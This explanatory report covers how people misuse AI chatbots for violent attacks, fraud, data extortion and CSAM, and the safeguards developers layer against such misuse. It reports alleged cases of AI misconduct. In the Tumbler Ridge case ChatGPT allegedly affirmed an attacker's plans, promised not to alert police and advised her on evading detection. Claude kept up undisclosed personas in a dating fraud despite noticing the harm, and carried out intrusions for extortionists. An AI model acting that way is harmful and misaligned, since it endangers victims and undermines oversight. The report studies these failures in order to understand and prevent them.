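# Use of AI chatbots and image generators for violence, theft and child sexual abuse material, and how developers try to stop it

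## Three kinds of misuse and the points at which a developer can intervene

AI chatbots and image generators produce text, computer code or pictures in response to a request in ordinary language. More than a billion people use them, mostly for writing, programming, study and everyday questions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, alone reaches more than one billion people a week and 2.5 million businesses, according to *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026). The company first announced a billion users in July 2026, counting users of its programming tool Codex as well as ChatGPT, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

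Some people use AI chatbots and image generators to plan violent attacks, steal money and make sexual images of children. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. It excludes harm from the system's own errors or aims, as when a chatbot tells a patient the wrong dose. A safeguard is any measure a developer (the company that builds the system) takes to prevent, detect or stop misuse.

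Nobody knows how common misuse is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It found many documented cases of AI-made material used for scams, blackmail and sexual imagery, but little systematic data on how often they occur or how much damage they do. Most of what the public knows comes from cases that developers, police and journalists happened to find and chose to publish.

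### Three ways to reach a model

A chatbot or image generator runs on a model, a program that learns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The model stores what it learns in its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as drafting a letter, finding a fault in a program and explaining a point of chemistry.

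Criminals do not always need the most capable AI models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company, which makes the Claude models, shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved the stronger Fable or Mythos class, which was an illicit attempt to train another model on Claude's answers.

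Most people use a model through a consumer app, on a website or a phone. The model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer sees both what the user types and what the model returns, and can usually link both to an account.

Businesses more often pay for an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. The developer uses a secret key, in effect a long password, to identify which customer to bill. The assistant on a shop's website may be a frontier model under the shop's name, and the person typing into it may have no dealings with the developer.

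The remaining route is to use an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines. Bengio and colleagues sort models into seven levels of access, from those no outsider can use to those whose developers publish the weights, training data and code. For misuse, the most important distinction by far is whether the developer runs the model or anyone can. Early in 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent tests.

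### How the three harms differ

Planned attacks are rare, and one may appear on a chatbot service only as a few conversations with one user, among a vast number of innocent ones on the same subjects. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) points out that people ask about violence because they have read the news, are frightened or angry, or are writing fiction or studying history. Someone with a real plan may never mention a target, a weapon or a date. Each message can look harmless even when the pattern across a long conversation, or several conversations, does not. A system that judges each message separately may get only one chance to identify someone planning an attack, and it will miss some of these people.

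Thieves tend to use AI repeatedly. A fraudster wants hundreds of persuasive messages, a convincing website and some code to sort through stolen data, and an office worker might make similar requests for lawful reasons. Computer intrusion is no easier to distinguish from lawful work, because security professionals break into systems with the owner's permission. Anthropic describes one intruder who claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000, through a legitimate scheme for reporting security flaws, from two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. But repeated use also gives the developer more evidence over time, and stopping an operation in its third week still spares the later victims.

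With child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which includes realistic images and videos made or altered by AI, the output is itself the crime, and no innocent purpose could justify it. On its own service, a developer doesn't have to guess what the user intends, as it does with the other two kinds of misuse, where the harm happens later and elsewhere. But *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim edition of the same international survey, reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making CSAM. Much of the production therefore happens where no developer is monitoring it.

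### Uplift

People planned attacks, stole money and abused children long before chatbots existed, so the use of a chatbot in a crime is little evidence by itself that the chatbot increased the harm. It is more useful to measure uplift, which is how much more harm a person can do with an AI system than with the other means available to them. Anthropic assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth.

The company's cases of hacking and data theft show roughly what it means by speed, scale and depth. On speed, one group broke into a software company and was stealing its data in bulk within hours. On scale, individual operators handled dozens of victims at once. Depth is the least clear, but it seems to mean how far an operation can reach into a target's systems and how much expert work it can draw on. Operators often did not understand the systems they had entered and left the model to find the valuable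 data.

Anthropic uses these measures for hacking, and they fit some other crimes better than others. They suit theft, where twice as many victims means about twice the harm. For a lone person planning an attack, scale is almost irrelevant, and what matters is whether the chatbot supplied something the person could not have found or worked out alone. For CSAM, speed and scale describe how many images one offender can produce, but a single image is already a crime.

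Uplift is also hard to measure for any crime, because it compares what happened with what would have happened without the AI, which nobody can observe. Bengio and colleagues discuss a related idea, marginal risk, which is the risk that a new model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. They warn that small increases can add up to a large one. A developer could truthfully describe each of ten releases as only slightly riskier than the last, even if together they greatly increased the risk to the public.

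Most of the detailed evidence above comes from Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude has a fairly small share of the public as users. In February 2026, 6% of US adults said they ever used Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT and 24% for Google's Gemini, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots*. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical. They show what skilled offenders can do with a model but are a poor guide to what the average offender does.

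### One request on its way through a hosted service

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the daily routine of a named person. A journalist might ask that, and so might a stalker. On a service that the developer hosts, the request can meet safeguards at five points:

1. **The model's training.** Before any user arrives, the developer has put the model through refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests or to answer them only in safe, general terms.
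2. **Screening.** A classifier, which is a separate model that scores text or images for a given kind of harm, checks the request on the way in and the answer on the way out. The service can then block the exchange or flag it for a closer look.
3. **Account review.** Trained staff read the flagged exchange together with the conversation around it and the user's earlier behaviour. They decide whether the person has broken the rules or may be dangerous, or whether the flag was a mistake.
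4. **A ban.** The developer closes the account, looks for other accounts belonging to the same person and tries to stop them opening new ones. The user can appeal.
5. **A report to an authority.** If staff believe the user may harm someone, they can make a referral, meaning a report to the police. Suspected child sexual exploitation goes, in the United States, to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs.

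OpenAI describes much the same sequence for ChatGPT and says it notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. This is the company's own account of its intended procedure, and it doesn't include how often each step works.

Anthropic also uses what its investigators learn from one banned operation to adjust how it detects later ones, and it shares some of this information with the authorities and other companies.

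Developers use several safeguards because each one sometimes fails. People keep inventing new jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. Bengio and colleagues report in the 2025 update that in developers' own tests of models released up to mid-2025, attackers with ten tries got through about half the time. If three safeguards each stopped 80% of harmful requests and failed independently, 0.8% of those requests would pass all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). That figure is a best case, because real safeguards do not fail independently. Wording that makes a request look innocent to the model may well make it look innocent to the classifier too, and the same update cites research in which attackers built inputs to defeat each layer in turn.

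### What changes on the other two routes

Through an API, the developer still trains the model and can still screen the traffic, but the later steps get harder because the account belongs to a business and the suspicious request came from one of its customers. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* makes it optional for the business to attach an identifier to each user's requests, and asks it to scramble the identifiers cryptographically to protect privacy. With identifiers, Anthropic can pinpoint violations more precisely. Without them, it may know only that one of a large customer's users asked for something alarming. Anthropic therefore advises businesses to make people sign up, and to warn, slow down or suspend those who repeatedly break the rules. This leaves part of the account review and banning to businesses that may have no staff for either.

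Stolen keys make this worse because the thief's requests trace back to the company that owns the key. Anthropic found one politically motivated hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely with stolen keys. Closing the account stops the requests, but it also cuts off the victim, and the thief can switch to another stolen key.

When a model runs on the user's own machine, the developer loses every point of intervention after training. No requests reach the developer, so it cannot screen them, review or close accounts, or report offenders to the police. A responsible business running the model would install a classifier, but an offender has no reason to. The only safeguard included in the download is refusal training, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that users can remove it far more easily from an open-weight model than from a closed one. They add that many users lack the skill or motive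 to do so, which gives some protection against casual misuse but very little against a determined offender. The developer also cannot recall the model after release. Websites that host the files can take them down, but copies already on people's computers remain.

### Two ways to be wrong

Every safeguard can miss a dangerous user or obstruct a harmless one. A false positive is a harmless request or user that the safeguard wrongly flags. Making a given safeguard stricter reduces misses but adds false positives, and loosening it does the reverse. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better safeguard.

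The number of users makes the trade-off severe. Suppose a service has a billion users, of whom one in a million, or 1,000 people, are planning violence. Its screening catches 99% of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest. It therefore flags 990 dangerous users and about a million harmless ones, so staff who review the flagged accounts find a real danger about once in a thousand. If the developer loosens the screening so that it flags only one harmless user in 100,000, the false positives fall to about 10,000, which a large team could review. But if the looser screening catches only 70% of the dangerous users, it misses 300 of them.

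That result occurs because attackers are rare. People who use a service for fraud are probably more common, and they leave more traces, so equally accurate screening would give reviewers more real cases for each false one.

False positives also do more harm at each step. A needless refusal annoys a novelist or a nurse for a minute. A review means a stranger reads a private conversation. A wrongful ban can cut someone off from a tool they need for work, and a mistaken referral may send police to the home of someone who did nothing. A developer can therefore be fairly quick to refuse, but needs much stronger evidence before it calls the police.

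## How people planning attacks have used chatbots

In June 2025 OpenAI closed the account of a teenage ChatGPT user who had been writing about gun violence. It considered telling the Canadian police about her but decided not to. Eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. The people behind at least four attacks in 2025 had also used chatbots, but the public record of what they typed and how the chatbots replied is less complete than in her case.

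### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Most of that record comes from the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against OpenAI. Survivors, relatives of the victims and the government of British Columbia are suing the company in a federal court in San Francisco, and an amended complaint of 8 December 2026 quotes the chat logs at length. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively, but its defence does not deny that ChatGPT produced the words, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 notes in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

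Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18 when she attacked a school in Canada, exchanged nearly 29,000 messages with ChatGPT. She kept returning to the subject of mass violence for more than a year, according to *ChatGPT helped Canada school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (Gene Johnson, Associated Press, 2026).

In spring 2025 she wrote that she thought about carrying out a mass-casualty attack, as Andrew Johnson of CTV News (2026) reports in *‘Barbie with a body count’*. ChatGPT allegedly replied that dark thoughts without intention to act on them are more common than people realise. For most people who type something like that, the answer would be true and perhaps even helpful. But she objected, writing that she enjoyed the thoughts and sometimes considered acting on them.

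In another exchange, she said she had access to guns and liked explosives. ChatGPT allegedly answered, "You're not just thinking anymore," and told her she had bridged fantasy and reality. She asked whether she should attack a mall in Edmonton, and what would stop her. According to the complaint, ChatGPT's reply included "I'm not calling the cops. I'm not turning you in." She also described a plan to bomb a mall in Calgary, which ChatGPT allegedly praised as tactical and ruthless.

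OpenAI's automated system flagged the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers. According to the magazine Mother Jones (2026), a group of employees debated whether to notify the police, and company leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. They banned the account instead. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported these events, and OpenAI later confirmed them.

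The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations Team recommended a referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The team includes specialists in counter-terrorism and in threat assessment, which means judging whether a worrying person is likely to turn violent. According to the complaint, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the company rejected the recommendation twice. The plaintiffs say it did so because it feared for its reputation and valuation. OpenAI denies that motive and says its chief executive, Sam Altman, took no part in the decision.

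How bad OpenAI's decision looks depends on what its reviewers saw. OpenAI says that many of the violent prompts were fantasy role-play, in which she travelled back in time or stood 600 metres tall. But the Calgary conversation was among those that led to the ban, so the flagged material included a target in a named city. She had also told ChatGPT that she was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a town so small that the police could probably have found her. The flagged material may have lacked a date for an attack. A threshold that requires an imminent threat will miss someone who is serious but in no hurry, and she waited eight months. Mother Jones found that OpenAI told Canadian government leaders in late February 2026 that it would now report the same account under its revised criteria.

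After the ban she signed in with another account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack. According to the complaint, she told ChatGPT why she had lost the first account, and it advised her on how to avoid detection in future. Over the following months she kept discussing mass murder. She played out the school shooting with ChatGPT dozens of times before carrying it out, according to court papers described in CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026).

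The plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT helped her fix a fault in a 3D-printed weapon part that she may have used in the attack, and that it told her a high enough death toll would make her infamous. When she wrote that she would probably go to jail if she were honest with a mental health professional, ChatGPT allegedly described therapy as a trap and offered to find her support from people who would not report her.

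OpenAI replied largely with counts, saying that ChatGPT had refused her prompts more than 1,800 times and sent her more than 500 messages urging her to seek professional help. These figures show that the safeguards often worked, but not how often they failed, because OpenAI has not said how many violent prompts ChatGPT answered. According to the complaint, ChatGPT refused one request about attacking a college class and then answered it 45 seconds later. OpenAI also says that more than 10,000 messages contained no reference to the school or to any plaintiff. That may help OpenAI show that it could not have foreseen this particular attack, but it has little bearing on whether she was dangerous.

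The two sides also disagree about the last months. The plaintiffs allege that updates to ChatGPT in autumn 2025 made violent content easier for her to get. According to IT之家, OpenAI answers that she complained about the new models after a run of cautious replies and wrote that she would switch to other AI tools, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If so, she may have done some of her later planning on services whose logs nobody has published. But according to the complaint, on the day of the attack she had a last conversation with ChatGPT about the timing of school shootings.

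On 10 February 2026 she shot and killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. She wounded 27 people before killing herself. These figures are from Gene Johnson's account of December 2026. His total of eight dead includes the two at home but not the shooter. Some news reports give the number of wounded only as "dozens", and some describe the assistant as a teacher.

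OpenAI began contacting the RCMP two days after the attack and gave it the second account. The public learned about the ban and the employees' concerns from press reports that The Canadian Press (2026) relayed on 20 February. In April, Altman apologised for the failure to alert the police.

Nobody knows whether a report from OpenAI to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. The police already knew her. In 2023 they went to her home after she started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms, and at one point they confiscated guns from the house and later returned them. Authorities say she used different guns in the attack. She had also been hospitalized involuntarily. A report would have given the police her own statements that she wanted to kill a large number of people, which they may not have had from these earlier contacts. But it might also have failed to prevent the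 attack, as the earlier warnings did.

At least one person may have known more about the attack than OpenAI did. US prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy, saying she chatted with Van Rootselaar for months, gave her advice and agreed to livestream the attack. They say she also agreed not to call the police, even after learning of the first two killings.

More documents may come out. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents for the commissioner's own investigation, and the company has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

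### Attacks in 2025 and later cases

On 1 January 2025 a 37-year-old soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He was the only person who died. Police recovered his ChatGPT history, in which he had asked about explosives and how to evade the authorities. They have not shown how much the answers helped him build the device.

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors gave the local television station WCTV ChatGPT logs from an account linked to the accused, a 20-year-old student. In the logs, the user asked when the student union was busiest and what happens in court to school shooters. About three minutes before the first shots, the user asked how to operate a shotgun, and ChatGPT answered and offered to adapt its answer to another model of shotgun.

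The logs also show a lonely and suicidal young man in the months before the attack. They establish what the user typed and what ChatGPT returned, but not who fired the shots. A jury had yet to decide that when Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 (Ars Technica, *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting*, 2026). OpenAI denies responsibility. It says it found the account after learning of the attack and gave the information to the police. It has told a federal court that it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

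The following month a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. The evidence that he used AI is limited. In a criminal complaint against a man accused of supplying chemicals for the bomb, federal investigators wrote that the bomber had looked up information about explosives in an AI chat application. The alleged supplier died in custody before trial, so no court tested the claim. The investigators did not say that the bomber had needed the application to build the bomb.

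Also in May 2025, a 16-year-old boy in Finland stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school. He had used ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare, according to court documents that CNN obtained and Mother Jones summarises. Finnish authorities counted hundreds of queries, including some about mass killings, methods of attack and concealing evidence. He also used a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan, according to researchers' analysis in Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Only Tumbler Ridge is a clearer case of someone using a chatbot throughout their preparation for an attack.

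In the best-documented later case, a Pittsburgh man pleaded guilty in March 2026 to stalking and violently threatening 11 women. According to court documents, he treated ChatGPT as a "therapist" and "best friend" and relied on it to justify his thinking. A lawsuit over a murder plot in North Carolina makes the still unproven allegation that ChatGPT fed a woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a personalised plan to help her kill him and get away with it, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*.

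Other lawsuits describe people who did not set out to use a chatbot for violence. In one, ChatGPT allegedly fuelled the paranoid beliefs of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. In another, Google's Gemini allegedly sent a deluded Florida man on armed "missions", one of them near Miami airport. If the allegations are true, these cases are mainly system failures rather than misuse. The two can overlap, though, because a person can move from delusion to planning violence within one long conversation.

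### Four kinds of help

Chatbots have helped attackers in four ways. They have supplied facts, such as how something works or when a place is busy. They have helped organise plans by putting steps in order, rehearsing the attack or drafting a manifesto. They have encouraged the user. They have also advised users on how to avoid detection by the police or the developer's safeguards. The table shows the main public evidence for each kind of help, and a dash means there is none.

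| Attack | Facts | Organisation | Encouragement | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | Police evidence | – | – | Police evidence |
| Florida State University | Chat logs | – | – | – |
| Palm Springs | Investigators' claim | – | – | – |
| Finland | Court documents | Researchers' analysis | – | Court documents |
| Tumbler Ridge | Logs quoted in a lawsuit | Logs quoted in a lawsuit | Logs quoted in a lawsuit | Logs quoted in a lawsuit |

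The table lists facts in every case, as expected given that most people use chatbots to look things up. It lists encouragement only in the Tumbler Ridge case. Encouragement may be rare, or investigators in the other cases may have released only the incriminating questions. A list of questions about explosives doesn't show the tone of the conversation around them. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs had thousands of messages to search and a reason to look for affirming replies.

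Advice on concealment is perhaps the most awkward kind for a developer. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's chatbot allegedly gave advice on evading OpenAI's own detection system.

### Whether the chatbots added anything

After the Las Vegas explosion, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had responded with information already public on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. If that account is complete, ChatGPT added almost nothing to what the soldier could have found with a search engine.

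The argument is mostly persuasive for single facts. The weapons in these cases were common, and the Florida gunman could have learned how a shotgun works from a search engine. That might have taken him a few minutes longer, and nobody knows whether the delay would have mattered.

The argument that the information is already online is weaker when the user needs the facts put together. Someone who finds the relevant web pages still has to judge which are reliable, apply them to the situation and work out what to do first. Andrea Ringrose, a threat-assessment practitioner in Vancouver, told Mother Jones that vulnerable people can now produce in a few minutes an action plan they could not have assembled themselves. A chatbot can also diagnose a user's specific problem, as ChatGPT allegedly did with the faulty weapon part. A knowledgeable friend or a hobbyists' forum could have done that too,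 though a friend might have asked what the part was for.

Chatbots can also encourage users, which the argument that the facts were already online doesn't address. Van Rootselaar's 29,000 messages, spread over a year or more, average as many as 80 a day. A manual can't reply, and few people would keep up a conversation about mass murder at that rate for months. Ringrose calls the result "facilitated fixation", in which people who dwell on a grievance and look for someone to validate it always have a system available that will.

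Another threat-assessment specialist, with a background in psychiatry, described half a dozen recent cases to the magazine. He said the people involved were insecure, and that getting information for their plans, even in plain technical answers, gave them a feeling of power and of getting away with something. If he is right, an answer containing only public information could still bring someone closer to acting, and supplying facts is harder to separate from encouraging an attack than OpenAI's argument assumes.

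Mother Jones consulted an expert with decades of case experience about its test of ChatGPT. He said that young mass shooters are often deeply ambivalent about killing others and themselves. Someone in this position, he said, needs to be asked what is wrong and, at the right moment, told plainly that the attack is a bad idea and that an adult can help. He found nothing in the test replies that addressed this ambivalence. The test was a journalist's simulation, but the complaint quotes similarly approving replies to a real attacker. On this account, part of the harm is that the chatbot gives practical answers without challenging the user, and so does nothing to strengthen the user's doubts.

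This evidence comes from Mother Jones interviews with five threat-assessment leaders, most of them anonymous, about confidential cases that outsiders cannot check. Threat assessors meet chatbot users only after something has alarmed a family, school or employer, so they never meet anyone whom a chatbot talked out of violence. One of the five also cautioned that individual cases do not prove that the technology alone can cause violence, because shooters usually have several motives and influences.

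The Tumbler Ridge case supports that caution. Van Rootselaar had a history of suicidal thoughts and drug abuse, and she spent a lot of time with violent and extremist material online. If prosecutors are right, the woman in Washington state was also encouraging her. ChatGPT at least sometimes told her to get help, which an extremist forum would probably not have done even once, let alone 500 times. A fair comparison has to include the possibility that she would have taken those conversations somewhere worse if ChatGPT had refused them all.

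Even so, fewer people can see a conversation with a chatbot than a post on a forum. Shooters often reveal their intentions beforehand, which threat-assessment professionals call leakage. On social media, a classmate or stranger may notice and report it, but with a chatbot, usually only the developer can. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) notes that officials look for extremists by monitoring social media, intercepting communications and listening to informants, and argues that AI can itself be an environment in which people radicalise. A private conversation with a chatbot has no other participant who could become an informant.

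On this evidence, chatbots probably added little to what these attackers could find out. They seem to have made it somewhat quicker and easier to turn information into a plan, though attacks this simple don't need much planning. The largest effect may be on the resolve of a few people who were already considering violence, but that effect has been measured the least.

### Why the number of cases cannot show a rise in attacks

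Threat-assessment professionals say they are seeing more high-risk cases that involve chatbots, and the published list of attacks has grown since January 2025. The list would have grown even if chatbots had no effect on violence, because more people now use them. ChatGPT did not exist in early 2022. If attackers in February 2026 resembled the US adults in that month's Pew survey, about 44% would have a ChatGPT history for the police to find, even if the chatbot had made no difference to them. The share of attackers who used mobile phones, and later search engines, would have grown for the same reason.

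Investigators have also become more likely to look for chatbot use. After the Las Vegas and Florida State cases, detectives have good reason to request a suspect's chat logs and journalists have good reason to report them, which must account for some of the apparent increase. Other cases go unnoticed. The specialist who described half a dozen cases said that most involved a risk of violence at work, and that investigators found the chatbot use only after opening the case for other reasons. He thinks companies are missing more cases because they don't know to look for them.

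Attacks of this kind are also so rare that their number varies from year to year by chance, and a handful of cases could not reveal a 10% rise or fall in the underlying rate. These cases also include only people who attacked. Mother Jones reports that in May 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* described a Texas teenager who spent hours with ChatGPT imagining an attack on his school, including which victims he would meet. OpenAI's leaders chose not to contact the authorities about him either, and as far as the company knows he has not hurt anyone. Someone who studied only attackers' logs would take conversations like his as a sign of coming violence, without knowing how many other users have had similar ones and never attacked anyone.

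A better test would compare attackers with people who had similar histories and the same access to chatbots but never attacked anyone. This would require combining the conversations held by developers with the histories held by the police, schools and hospitals. Privacy law and company secrecy keep these records apart, often for good reasons, so outside researchers are unlikely to be able to make the comparison soon.

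## How criminals use AI models to steal money

Thieves use AI models mainly to help them deceive people into sending money, as in romance, investment and impersonation scams, or to help them break into an organisation's computers, copy its data and demand payment for keeping the data private. Scammers mainly need large amounts of text in the victim's language, while intruders need working code and the time to use it on one victim after another. The evidence that AI has changed these crimes is stronger for intrusions than for scams.

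### Deceiving people

A typical scammer makes contact, stirs up a strong feeling such as attraction, greed or fear, and then takes the money. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) calls these stages the ping, the zing and the sting. Swindlers followed much the same steps by letter and telegram in the nineteenth century.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes all three stages of one romance scam. The scammers, who were very likely in Cambodia, posed as a dating and escort agency for young men in Indonesia. They bought social media adverts aimed at people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. These led to a chatbot playing a flirtatious receptionist, which asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted and sent him to the messaging app Telegram. There, workers using ChatGPT and automated replies continued the conversation in increasingly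 sexual terms. Once a man trusted them, a "mentor" took over and pressed him to pay to complete "missions", each more expensive than the last. Finally, the scammers invented fees to extract one large payment, which they called the "kill", and blocked him.

The group also used ChatGPT for much of its office work, including translating between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff and writing daily reports listing how much the group hoped to take from each man at the end of the scam. In a few cases, workers gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

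The scammers' messages to ChatGPT suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify this, and staff may exaggerate when they report to a supervisor.

Another network, also very likely in Cambodia, targeted people who had already lost money to scams. It invented at least six law firms, impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and offered to recover the lost money. The scammers promised to charge nothing until the victim had the money back, then asked for deposits and a 15% "service fee" in advance. They used ChatGPT mostly for translation, sometimes asking for American English or a lawyer's style. Some accounts also produced fake membership cards for lawyers, and confidentiality agreements meant to discourage victims from seeking help elsewhere.

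In both of these operations, people still handled many of the conversations with ChatGPT's help. Anthropic investigated a fraud in which a China-based app studio had Claude play most of the characters by itself. The studio built more than 20 dating apps and advertised the profiles as all human, but about three in four were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Users paid for in-app coins to keep messaging, and the studio instructed Claude never to reveal that it was automated.

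Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day. Someone typing one message a minute for eight hours would send 480, so the studio would have needed about 350 people typing every day to match it.

The operation still needed gig workers to make live video calls and follow users on social media, which made the apps seem genuine. Another company's model partly automated their conversations by suggesting three replies for the worker to choose from.

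A single conversation in the fraud was hard to distinguish from one on an ordinary role-play or companion app. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few of them, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning, including when users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but carried on. Anthropic does not say how much money users lost.

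AI clearly let these groups hold fluent conversations cheaply, often in languages their staff did not speak well. It is harder to tell whether AI made the scams more persuasive, because OpenAI and Anthropic could see the scammers' prompts and the models' replies but had no comparable group of scammers working without AI. OpenAI thinks the targeted adverts were a key reason the Indonesian scam drew people in, and that how scammers choose to reach victims matters a great deal regardless of how much AI they use.

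The savings on labour may also be smaller than they look. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), organised criminal groups in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, using trafficking victims as forced labour. A gang that pays its workers little or nothing saves little on wages by automating their work, and gains more from being able to approach people in any country.

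Potential victims use the same chatbots. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it for scams. The ratio doesn't measure which side gained more, because a person who pastes in a suspicious message may save their own money, while a scammer who translates one advert may reach thousands of people.

### Breaking in and demanding payment

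In the summer of 2025, one criminal used Claude Code, a programming tool that lets the model write and run code, to extort organisations including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025).

Claude helped at every stage. It searched for organisations with weak defences, helped the criminal enter their networks, and copied and sorted the data. The criminal then threatened to publish the data, rather than locking victims' computers until they paid, as traditional ransomware does. Claude read the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could afford, then wrote a ransom note tailored to that victim. Most demands were for between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, usually due within two or three days,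 and a few were higher. Anthropic does not say how many victims paid.

Sorting and pricing the stolen data may have mattered as much as the break-ins. Stolen data is often a mass of unfamiliar files, and a thief who can't tell which of them would embarrass the victim has little to bargain with. Identifying those files used to take hours of reading or an accomplice who knew the industry. One person could hardly have done that alone for 17 victims in a month.

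A year later, Anthropic reported on several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to leak it. The groups used different tools but followed much the same steps. They gathered login credentials in bulk, checked which ones worked, used those to get further into the victim's systems, copied the data, and sold it or demanded payment.

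One affiliate broke into a company that supplies online software and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies. These tokens let a person into an account without a password. AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps with little supervision, did nearly all of the work. In another case, intruders used a single stolen credential to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

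The intruders took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records. They put the data on a public website to pressure the company to pay. At an airline, they gained access to systems holding the records of tens of millions of passengers. Some intruders also stole their victims' keys for AI services and used one of these keys to run further attacks for about three weeks.

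The same report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who targeted hotel booking and financial technology companies. After stealing about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim, they tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it through extortion or sale. They then turned to AI companies. After finding a method that worked on one, they tried it on about thirty in roughly four days, with small changes for each.

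Anthropic could observe much more of the crime in intrusions than either company could in scams, because Claude was carrying out the attacks. The speed of the attacks is also hard to explain without automation. But these are the cases Anthropic found most notable, and ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. A US blockchain intelligence firm thought a North Korean unit was probably responsible, according to Scripps News' *North Korean hackers suspected in record $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft* (2026). The Record reported in November that the FBI also blamed North Korea.

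Binance says the hackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of the company's internal AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). Over several months, these helped the hackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on the wallets that control Binance's cryptocurrency (EconoTimes, 2026, *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign*). Binance said it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October, which protects its customers but does not mean anyone recovered the money from the thieves.

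How much AI mattered is in dispute. Binance lists its AI tool among the means of attack. The security executive Ori Segal accepts that, but argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only novelty was the hijacking of the victim's own AI tool, and that the other steps needed no AI.

The previous record theft gives his argument some support. In 2025 hackers stole $1.46 billion from another exchange, Bybit, after compromising the laptop of a software developer at an outside platform that Bybit relied on (Gerut, 2026). Thieves can therefore reach an exchange's money without using an AI tool inside the exchange. But the AI tool could still have been essential at Binance if the hackers had no other way to reach the wallet engineers. Novelty is a poor guide to the tool's importance, which depends on what alternatives the hackers had at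 that point.

The case also differs from the others because the AI belonged to the victim. A developer checking its customers for criminals would have found only Binance, a legitimate business that was entitled to use the tool.

### What the FBI's figures show

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects complaints from the public. Its report on 2025, published in April 2026, included a section on AI for the first time in the center's 25-year history, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The table uses the FBI totals to compare all complaints with those that mentioned AI. The averages for investment fraud and for everything else are calculated from those totals.

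| | All complaints | Complaints mentioning AI |
|---|---|---|
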